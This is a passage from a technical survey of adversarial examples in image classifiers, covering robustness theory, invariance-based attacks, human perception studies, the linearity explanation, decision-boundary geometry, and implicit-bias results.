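An input of class $y$ is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the rest, so the answer is still $y$. Overlapping classes therefore don't explain why classifiers fail on these datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict, and blame current training methods for the trade-off researchers see in practice.

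However, the proof uses the complete classes, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that any closer pairs are too rare to show up in the test sets.

Knowing that a robust classifier exists also isn't enough to find it. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) describes two classes in the plane that are just far enough apart for only one straight line to be perfectly robust. Any line between the classes is perfectly accurate, but finding the robust one takes training examples from the very edges of the classes. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise says the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and finds that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

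L-infinity separation is also a fairly easy test to pass. Two CIFAR-10 photographs count as 0.212 apart if a single colour value differs by 54 out of 255, however alike they are otherwise. More importantly, the distance between two photographs isn't the distance from either one to the true boundary, because the nearest image that people would call a dog may not be a photograph anyone has taken.

Measuring the distance to the true boundary requires a task where a program can recompute the correct label after every change. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) built a task where a classifier has to tell whether a curve in a 60-by-60-pixel drawing crosses itself. A list of numbers determines each curve, so they could change the numbers to bend the curve, then check whether it still crossed itself. A network they trained on 66 million drawings reached 98.75%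 accuracy on new ones.

Bending the curves to fool the network barely reduced its accuracy, which was still 94.8% under the most effective attack of this kind. Larger changes flipped the correct label more often, but they also tended to make the drawings easier to classify. Changing the pixels directly did far more damage. Accuracy fell to 12.86% with an L2 budget of 0.15, at which the change is very hard to spot.

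Even here, the pixel attack relies on the usual assumption that small pixel changes leave the correct label unchanged. The program labels curves, not pixels, and Kindermans and Staats say the true boundary isn't defined in pixel space. But they could still check whether the attacked drawings were borderline cases before the attack. About 53% of the network's ordinary mistakes were on curves within the smallest distance they tested from the true boundary, compared with 6% of all curves. The drawings on which pixel attacks succeeded were about as far from the boundary as drawings in general. So doubt about the correct label may explain many of the ordinary errors in this task, but it can't explain most of the adversarial ones.

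### When the right answer changes and the model's doesn't

A classifier can also fail by ignoring a change that matters. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call the result an invariance-based adversarial example, where $f(x') = f(x)$ although $c(x') \neq c(x)$. The move from 0.53 to 0.47 in the AND network is one such case.

To find such examples in images, they built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers. Some of these are the logits, the scores that determine the class probabilities, and the rest don't affect the classification. They combined the logits from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. It looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes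 as the first. The network was a reasonably good classifier, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18, a common network. A gradient-based search found the same failure in a conventional network.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual loss, which trains a network to use enough evidence to predict the label, but not to use all of it. But they don't limit the size of the changes an attacker can make, so the distinction between the two kinds of failure depends only on the starting point. An image of a dog that the network classifies as a cat is an ordinary adversarial example if the attacker started from a dog, and an invariance-based one if the attacker started from a cat.

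Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for invariance-based examples within a budget. Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different correct class. Robust training usually aims to minimise

$$\Pr\left[\,\exists\, \delta,\ \|\delta\| \le \epsilon : f(x+\delta) \neq y\,\right]$$

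where $y$ is the original label, as in the corrupted-instance definition. If $\epsilon$ is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, this objective asks the classifier to keep its answer even where the correct answer has changed. A smaller budget avoids the problem for that input, but leaves the classifier free to fail on larger changes that don't matter to people.

No single budget solves both problems, because the pixel distance between two images is a poor measure of how different they look to people. In one illustration from Tramèr and colleagues, a perturbation with an L2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is invisible. A distance that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve this, but they prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task.

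They tested the idea on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm found a similar training digit of another class, shifted or rotated it to line up, and moved the test digit towards it within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% agreed on a label other than the original.

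| L-infinity budget | Label changed, automated attack | Label changed, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, but people could often see a different digit after a change of 0.4 or less. A perturbation budget is therefore not necessarily safe just because it is smaller than the distance between classes in the dataset.

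Tramèr and colleagues next gave the digits that had changed class to several models. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label to 33% of them. A network adversarially trained with the same budget, on perturbed digits that kept their original labels, gave it to none. One defence is mathematically proven to keep the original label for at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but the original label is wrong once a digit has turned into another digit. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported that robust training makes models more vulnerable in this way, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

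Such models can still do well on ordinary test images because MNIST contains so few in-between digits. Its digits are centred and straightened, and some crude cues work better in the dataset than they should. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes something an 8.

MNIST is an extreme case because its images are simple and the changes allowed are large. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite one study that reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10 with changes of 25/255, and another in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print. So the assumption that small changes preserve the label looks reasonable for photographs at the usual 8/255, but poor for MNIST at 0.3 or above.

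### Images with no correct label

Nguyen and colleagues (2015) produced images that people see as static or abstract patterns but that networks confidently label as familiar objects. These images don't need to start from a photograph, so there may be no original label to compare with. The error-region definition doesn't resolve this, because it requires a correct label for the image itself.

Tramèr and colleagues handle such inputs by adding a "garbage class" for anything that people can't label. If garbage is the correct answer, a classifier without that option is wrong about every such image. Since most points in the input space look like static, the classifier would then disagree with people across almost the whole space. Tramèr and colleagues instead require a classifier to agree with people only on inputs that people can assign to a real class. This is more useful for explaining why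 small perturbations work, because a slightly altered photograph still has a class. The static images also show that a high softmax probability is no evidence that an input belongs to any of the classes. A classifier without a garbage class has to pick a real label, but it doesn't have to give that label a high probability.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could predict a network's label for an adversarial image more reliably than chance, even when the image looked like static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that this agreement is weak and comes from educated guesses. For instance, if there are few choices and one suits the colours in the picture, people can guess it without seeing any object. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell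 to near chance. Even reliable guesses would not show that people perceive the images as the network does.

### Do the same perturbations sway people?

Elsayed and colleagues tried to fool people with perturbations designed to fool neural networks. They attacked ten networks at once, since perturbations that work on many models are more likely to transfer to a new one, and blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye. They limited the perturbations to an L-infinity norm of 32 out of 255, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and large enough for people to notice. Each of 38 participants saw an image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and then had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

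Perturbations might just make images harder to see, so the researchers also showed images with the same perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping preserves the perturbation's overall statistics, but the flipped version had almost no effect on networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on images with the flipped perturbation. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people might have to label an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" as either a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's class more often than chance.

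*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same numbers of participants and apparently the same data. Error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the attack than with the flipped control (95% confidence interval), a medium-sized effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.66). In a version of the cat and dog task with no time limit, people made errors on 13.5% of attacked images and 8.9% of controls. The researchers concede that part of the original effect may come from perturbations covering important parts of the picture.

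They therefore ran three further experiments with smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 out of 255, and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, they might see a photograph of something other than a cat or a truck, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and be asked which looked more like a cat.

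| Comparison | Participants | Bias towards the networks' choice (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards the true class, or away from it | 389 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Perturbed towards a wrong class, or with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Perturbed towards one wrong class, or towards another | 389 | 0.05 to 0.07 |

A bias of zero would mean that the perturbation had no effect on people's choices. The effect was small, but it appeared for every class tested and grew with the size of the perturbation. This is good evidence that the perturbations contain something that both people and networks can detect. It doesn't show that people misclassify the images, because neither choice in these experiments contradicted what was in the photograph.

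The results don't contradict the usual labelling assumption for people who can look as long as they like, but labels from people who had only 63 milliseconds would put the true boundary in a different place. Elsayed and colleagues rely on this difference when they say they fooled their participants without changing the true class, because the perturbed images generally still look like the original class to someone with unlimited time. They point out that anyone who wants to fool people with unlimited time will need a better source of correct answers than human labels.

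## How can changes too small to see add up to a different answer?

The first published guess was that neural networks compute very irregular functions. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit, and compared them to the rational numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gives an example of a possible classifier like this. It has to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and it gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, so random testing would almost certainly miss the errors, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin point out that the analogy gives no reason why training would produce such a strange rule.

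Some of Szegedy and colleagues' own results also fit poorly with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. They trained two small networks on one half of the MNIST training digits and a third on the other half. They then stretched each network's adversarial perturbations from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1, without changing their direction. The stretched perturbations still fooled their original network on every digit, though they should often have overshot a small pocket. Stretching also raised the error rates on the other two networks from 5–26% to 22–98%. Random noise of the same size caused errors on fewer than 3% of digits.

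### Many small changes that all push the same way

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The argument starts with a classifier that has two classes and a single score, $z(x) = w \cdot x + b$. It gives one label if the score is positive and the other if the score is negative. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, which is the sum of $w_i \delta_i$ over all the inputs. If each input may change by at most $\epsilon$, the attacker does best by moving every input by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

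$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average absolute weight. Each input contributes a tiny amount, but all the contributions have the same sign, so they add up. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and the usual budget of 8/255 change the score by about 0.96. If the classifier turns its score into a probability with the sigmoid function, a score of 0.96 corresponds to a probability of 72%, so the attacker can overturn any answer given with less than 72% confidence. With weights five times as large, this threshold is over 99%.

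Random noise does far less. Suppose the absolute weights are all equal and each input moves by $\epsilon$ up or down at random. The contributions then mostly cancel, and the typical change in the score is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.017. That is some 55 times smaller than the attacker's change, because the square root of 3,072 is about 55. (With unequal weights the ratio is smaller, but usually still large.)

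So a single flat boundary is enough to produce the combination that puzzled Szegedy and colleagues. The errors fill a large connected region beyond the boundary rather than being scattered like the rational numbers, but a random step from a nearby image almost never goes far enough toward the boundary to reach them.

### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network isn't linear, but its designers build it from parts that nearly are, because such networks are easier to train. The common rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reasoned that an attack designed for linear models should therefore work on networks too. It treats the loss $\ell_y$ on the correct label as if it were linear around the image, and takes one step:

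$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell_y(x)\right)$$

For a two-class linear classifier, this fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget exactly. One such classifier, which separated handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% before the attack and 99% after it, with a budget of 0.25. For anything else the step is an approximation, but it worked well on the networks of the time:

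| Model | Dataset | Budget | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with ten classes | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The MNIST changes are as large as a quarter of the range from black to white, so they are easy to see, though people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget is on a rescaled range, where the pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5. On ImageNet, GoogLeNet classified a photograph differently after changes within a budget of 0.007, which is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

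The last row of the table shows a radial basis function network, a model that is far from linear and responds strongly only to inputs near certain points. The attack often fooled it, but it had almost no confidence in its wrong answers, compared with 60.6% confidence on ordinary digits. Linearity may also explain why networks confidently label random noise, since a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data. The maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of random noise images, while the radial basis function network did so for none.

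The paper also plots all ten scores for one digit as the perturbation grows along the attack direction. The scores follow nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persist over a wide range of perturbation sizes. A maxout network trained on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Averaging twelve networks didn't help much either. An attack on the whole group caused errors on 91.1% of digits, so the errors aren't just specific to individual networks, in which case averaging would remove them.

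When a linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the radial basis function network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. This suggests that part of what the maxout network learned resembles a linear classifier. It is weaker evidence that the network is linear near each image, because the success of a single step shows only that the gradient points in a useful direction, and the function could still curve a good deal along that step.

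Small changes can also grow as they pass through a network's layers. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which each layer of AlexNet, a network for ImageNet photographs, could multiply the difference between two inputs. The factors for its eight layers with weights ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. This is only an upper bound, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer hardly stretches at all. The large bound therefore doesn't prove that any small change has a large effect, although a small bound would have ruled that out.

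### Is linearity enough?

Tanay and Griffin accept that the attacker's effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, but point out that the score itself usually grows too. For the two-class classifier above, the smallest L-infinity change that reaches the boundary is

$$\frac{|z(x)|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

If we double all the weights and the constant $b$, the same attack changes the score by twice as much, but the score also starts twice as far from zero, so the input's distance from the decision boundary stays the same.

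Researchers tested the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which gives over 50 times as many inputs. They trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with the widest possible margin between the classes, on each version. Both classifiers made errors on 2.7% of the test digits. Fooling them on 99% required changes with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, and the attacked digits looked much the same at both sizes.

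So more pixels alone don't make a classifier more vulnerable. But enlarging a digit adds almost no new information, and the new pixels support the same answer as the old ones. If extra inputs instead bring weak and often contradictory evidence, their contributions to the score partly cancel. The score then grows more slowly than the attacker's effect on it, so adding inputs can make the classifier more vulnerable.

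Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is always random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier had weights near zero on the left half and nearly equal weights on the right. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and then people can't tell which class the image belongs to either. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, yet a change of 8/255 per pixel is far too small to reach the boundary.

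Tanay and Griffin's remaining objection is that the perturbations look different for linear classifiers and deep networks. For a linear classifier on MNIST, the perturbation is visible and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, while GoogLeNet's is invisible and looks like fine-grained noise. They conclude that we can learn little from the linear examples about why much more sophisticated networks fail.

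These objections show that linear behaviour in high dimensions is not enough by itself to explain adversarial examples. The calculation still shows how small changes can combine, but it doesn't explain why a trained classifier's scores are so small compared with the total of its weights.

### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Tanay and Griffin propose that the learned boundary can separate the classes correctly and still lie very close to both. Natural images occupy only a thin part of the input space. The boundary may run between the classes within that part, but tilt so far outside it that it passes very close to the data.

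Two dimensions are enough to show this. Put one class at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and suppose that only the first coordinate matters for the correct label. The true boundary is then the vertical line through the origin. Let the learned boundary also be a straight line through the origin, at right angles to the unit vector

$$c = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$$

The score $c \cdot x$ is $\cos\theta$ for the first class and $-\cos\theta$ for the second, so the classifier gets both right at any angle below 90 degrees. Since $c$ has length 1, $\cos\theta$ is also the distance from either class to the boundary.

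| Angle $\theta$ | Distance to the boundary | Nearest boundary point to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 80° | 0.17 | (0.970, −0.171) |
| 89° | 0.017 | (0.9997, −0.0174) |

At 89 degrees, an attacker can cross the boundary by moving the point slightly downwards. The first coordinate, which is the only one that matters, changes by 0.0003. In two dimensions, a random nudge would often cross the boundary too, but with thousands of dimensions it would rarely go far enough in the right direction.

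The points in a real class vary, so tilting the boundary usually lowers accuracy. Suppose the second coordinate is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. A point is then misclassified when its second coordinate is more than $\cot\theta/\sigma$ standard deviations from zero on the wrong side. At 89 degrees, the error rate is about 4% if $\sigma$ is 0.01, but only about 1 in 4,000 if $\sigma$ is 0.005. Tilting the boundary in directions where the data barely vary therefore barely raises the error rate, and a test on ordinary data will hardly detect it.

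Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the line that joins the average images of the two classes. They trained classifiers to tell 3s from 7s and varied the strength of regularisation, a constraint that keeps a classifier from following its training data too closely. The angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at a strength between the two. When regularisation was weaker than this, the classifier tilted towards directions in which the digits barely varied, and its adversarial perturbations became faint and noisy, much like GoogLeNet's.

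They produced the same effect in the black-and-white task by replacing 5% of the images with pure noise. A regularised classifier tilted by only about 3 degrees, but an unregularised one tilted by 87 degrees to classify every noisy training image correctly. The unregularised classifier then had adversarial examples that people could barely distinguish from the originals. So a linear classifier can have strong adversarial examples or almost none on the same task, depending on how it fits the data.

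Whitening, a common preprocessing step, produced an extreme case. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, which magnifies directions that contain little more than rounding errors. The resulting classifier misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but perturbations of length around $10^{-18}$ could fool it. Random noise could fool it too, which isn't typical of deep networks.

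All of this evidence comes from linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin hypothesise that something similar happens in deep networks, where the boundary can bend. If they are right, regularisation might solve the problem, though they say that nobody yet knows how to regularise deep networks effectively.

### How flat are the boundaries of real networks?

Measuring a deep network's boundary directly is difficult because each image has thousands of directions to check. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in which the boundary is closest. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They limited the search to 50 directions per image, and found all 50 for every image.

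The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. For a normally trained network, Paiton and colleagues' figures imply that a change with an L2 length of 0.25 fooled it on 98 of the 100 images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. At a length of 0.5, each of the first ten directions worked on every image. The boundary was also usually close along random mixtures of the 50 directions, although the researchers could count only mixtures that reached it before any pixel left its valid range. For the normally trained network, sometimes as few as 40% of the mixtures did so. On MNIST, they found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

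Paiton and colleagues say that this contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated, and it is strong evidence against scattered pockets, at least on CIFAR-10. But Szegedy and colleagues also thought that random sampling would rarely find adversarial examples. That remains true, because 50 directions are a small part of a space with 3,072 dimensions.

A boundary can be close in many directions without being flat. To measure how much it bends, let $F = z_i - z_j$ be the difference between the scores for the correct label $i$ and a wrong label $j$. The boundary between the two labels is where $F = 0$, and its curvature along a unit direction $v$ within the boundary is

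$$\kappa(v) = -\frac{v^{\top} H v}{\|\nabla F\|_2}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. The curvature is zero where the boundary is flat, positive where it bends towards the image and negative where it bends away. After a short distance $t$ along the surface, the boundary has moved away from a flat one by about $\kappa t^2/2$. This formula doesn't suit ReLU networks, which consist of linear pieces joined at sharp edges, so Paiton and colleagues used smooth units instead.

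In curvature measurements for 50 images, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others at every boundary point. These results only partly support local linearity. The boundary near an image is broad and continuous, as the linear explanation predicts, but it curves more in the directions an attacker would use than in random ones.

Random noise offers a separate test of flatness. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of the images they had already attacked successfully. These were up to two, five or ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation. The table gives the share of images on which at least one random perturbation caused an error. GTSRB contains images of German road signs, and Fashion MNIST contains small pictures of clothes.

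| Dataset | Inputs | Up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

Sutton and colleagues proved that if the boundary near an image is flat, the chance that a random perturbation crosses it shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs, $n$, grows. We can compare this with the CIFAR-10 row. A random step of length $L$ typically moves about $L/\sqrt{n}$ in any particular direction. For CIFAR-10, a step ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary would have to move about 5.5 times the typical amount toward the boundary to reach it. Even with 2,000 tries per image, that should happen for only about 3 images in 100,000, but random steps crossed the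 boundary for about 41% of images.

A flat boundary therefore explains why modest noise almost always fails, but not why large noise succeeds so often. The attack may have missed the closest boundary points. If those points were a little over a third closer than the attack suggested, a flat boundary would give roughly the observed success rate. Otherwise, the boundary must bend towards the image further out, or the noise must reach other parts of the boundary.

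Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested local linearity in ReLU networks, which are exactly linear until one of their units switches on or off. Their algorithm finds every point on a line between two inputs where this linearity breaks. They found that an image and its fast gradient sign example lie in different linear regions, and that there is more non-linearity in that direction than in a random one. They say this refutes the core assumption of the linear explanation. It does refute the strict version, that the network is a single linear function between the two images. But the network's output can stay nearly linear across many regions if its slope changes only slightly at each crossing, so the number of regions doesn't show how good the linear approximation is.

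Training that makes networks more robust provides stronger evidence against the claim that they are too linear. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moves the boundary further from the images and makes it flatter. Sotoudeh and Thakur likewise found that networks trained with DiffAI, a method designed to make them robust, are much less non-linear. If linearity itself caused the weakness, these networks should be easier to fool, but they aren't. The distance formula suggests that a flat boundary is dangerous only when the top label's lead over the next one is small compared with how fast an attacker can reduce it.

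## Why does fitting the training data leave the boundary in the wrong place?

Training computes the loss only at the training inputs. It therefore constrains the classifier's scores at those inputs much more tightly than it constrains how fast the scores change as an attacker moves an input away from them.

A linear classifier with score $z(x) = w \cdot x + b$ shows how much this can leave open. Suppose that $v$ is a direction at right angles to every training input, so $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for each of them. Adding $v$ to the weights changes no training score:

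$$(w + v) \cdot x_i + b = w \cdot x_i + b$$

Adding $v$ doesn't change the loss, however long $v$ is. But the distance from $x_i$ to the boundary is $|z(x_i)|/\|w+v\|_2$, which shrinks towards zero as $v$ grows. So a robust classifier and a fragile one can agree on all of the training data, and on any test input that is a combination of training inputs. The starting weights and the updates determine which one we get. Researchers call a training method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well its implicit bias, and they usually credit it with helping networks to generalise.

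Real images vary little in most directions, so the training data does little to fix the boundary's position along them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, measured how much the standard datasets vary in each direction. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. The corresponding numbers for MNIST are 86 and 153 out of 784.

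### Weights that training never touches

Melamed and colleagues study the extreme case, in which the training data have no variance at all in some directions. Their network has $d$ inputs, $m$ hidden neurons and one output:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\, \sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the ReLU, the labels are $1$ and $-1$, and the sign of $N(x)$ is the network's answer. Training changes the first-layer weights $w_i$ and leaves the $u_i$ alone. With the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yN(x)})$, a training input $x_j$ with label $y_j$ contributes this gradient for neuron $i$:

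$$\nabla_{w_i} \ell = -\frac{y_j\, u_i\, \sigma'(w_i \cdot x_j)}{1 + e^{y_j N(x_j)}}\; x_j$$

Everything in front of the final $x_j$ is a single number, so each training step adds some combination of training inputs to $w_i$. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace $P$, so does every combination of them. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$ therefore still has its random starting value when training ends.

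This leftover part makes no difference to inputs in $P$, which is why neither training nor testing reveals it. It starts to matter as soon as an attacker steps out of $P$. Suppose that a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs and the data vary only in the first, which is 55 for one class and −55 for the other. A standard initialisation draws each weight from a normal distribution with variance 1/3,072, so the other 3,071 weights have a combined length of about 1. Training can reach a score of 3, where the loss is already below 0.05, by bringing the first weight to about 0.054. The distance to the learned boundary is then

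$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{0.054^2 + 1^2}} \approx 3$$

although the true boundary is 55 away if only the first input matters. Starting all the weights at a tenth of the usual size increases the distance from 3 to about 26.

For the ReLU network, Melamed and colleagues prove that at any input in $P$, the output has a slope perpendicular to $P$ of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

where $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active at that input and $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions are perpendicular to the data. (The probability that this holds is at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$.) The more dimensions the data leave unused, the steeper the slope.

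A steep slope doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the function could level off before the answer changes. A second theorem constructs one. If the network's answer is positive, the perturbation adds the leftover weights of all the neurons with a negative $u_i$ and subtracts those of the neurons with a positive $u_i$. The same direction works for every input in $P$, with its sign reversed for negative answers, though the required length varies. The proof requires $\ell \geq 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which limits a network with 3,072 input dimensions to about eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a technical limitation of the proof.

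They also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits compressed to 32 directions, and on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space. They made the first layer's starting weights smaller and attacked 200 points. Unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data then needed larger changes, while attacks within the data subspace needed about the same change as before. Since only the starting weights differed, this is good evidence that leftover weights cause part of the weakness. L2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, also helps because it gradually removes weights that aren't needed to fit the data.

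Both datasets lie exactly in a subspace because the researchers put them there. Real photographs vary at least slightly in most directions, so training adjusts the weights in those directions too. It may adjust them too little, or it may tilt the boundary to fit a few unusual images. The theorems don't cover either case.

### A preference for fragile networks

Leftover weights can't be the only problem, because training can also choose a fragile solution in directions where it has plenty of data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for two-layer ReLU networks by using a known property of gradient descent. Once such a network classifies all of its training data correctly, its parameters $\theta$ keep growing, but their direction settles at a stationary point of this problem:

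$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \geq 1 \text{ for every training input}$$

Training favours the smallest parameters that still give every training input a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In a linear classifier that meets this condition, small weights keep the boundary far from the training inputs, so one might expect the same preference to make networks robust.

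Suppose there are $m = 1{,}000$ training inputs in $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions, 500 in each class, all at right angles to one another and each about 55 long. One network that fits this data, taken from the paper's proof that robust networks exist, has a separate neuron for each training input $x_j$, with weights $2x_j/d$ and a bias of −1. That neuron outputs 1 for its own input and 0 for all the others. Only one neuron is active at $x_j$, and an attacker starting there needs a change longer than $\sqrt{d}/4$, or about 14, to flip the answer.

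Another solution has just two neurons, one for each class, and each neuron's weights are the sum of its class's training inputs divided by $d$. It also gives every training input a score of exactly 1 or −1. But with this solution, the attacker can move a little against all 1,000 training inputs at once, and the small effects add up, so a change of length $\sqrt{d/m}$, or about 1.75, brings the score to zero.

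The fragile network has much smaller parameters than the robust one. If we rescale each neuron to make its parameters as small as possible without changing its output, $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$ is about 1,000 for the robust network and 0.8 for the fragile one.

Gradient descent may not reach the solution with the smallest weight norm, because it can converge to a stationary point that isn't a minimum. Vardi and colleagues therefore proved that, under their assumptions, a small perturbation can fool the network at every stationary point. This perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum of the training inputs in one class minus the sum of those in the other. Because it depends only on the training data, the same perturbation works on every training input and on every two-layer network that this kind of training could produce, whatever its width. This is one possible reason why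 adversarial examples transfer between models.

The theorem covers only training inputs, and only datasets with fewer examples than dimensions. Vardi and colleagues report that in experiments the same small perturbation changed the network's classification of almost all examples even in much larger datasets. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both restrictions by assuming that the data form $k$ clusters with centres nearly at right angles to one another. They proved that the trained network classifies new inputs correctly, but that a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ still changes its classification of nearly all of them.

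If each cluster is tight, a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training example would be accurate on the same data, and an attacker would have to change an input by an amount of order $\sqrt{d}$ to fool it. So in this case the training data contain enough information for a robust classifier, and the failure comes from how the network learns.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, worked out what the network learns on such data. Each hidden neuron's weights come to point along the average of the cluster centres in its class, as in the two-neuron solution above. The three results rest on different assumptions:

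| Result | Data | Training | Inputs that a small change flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | Nearly orthogonal inputs, at most about $d/3$ of them | Infinitely small steps, continued without end | All training inputs |
| Frei and colleagues | Clusters with nearly orthogonal centres; at least $k \ln^2 d$ training inputs | Infinitely small steps, continued without end | Almost all new inputs |
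| Li and colleagues | Clusters with exactly orthogonal centres; $d$ at least of order $k^{10}$ | A finite number of steps from very small starting weights; second layer fixed | Almost all new inputs |

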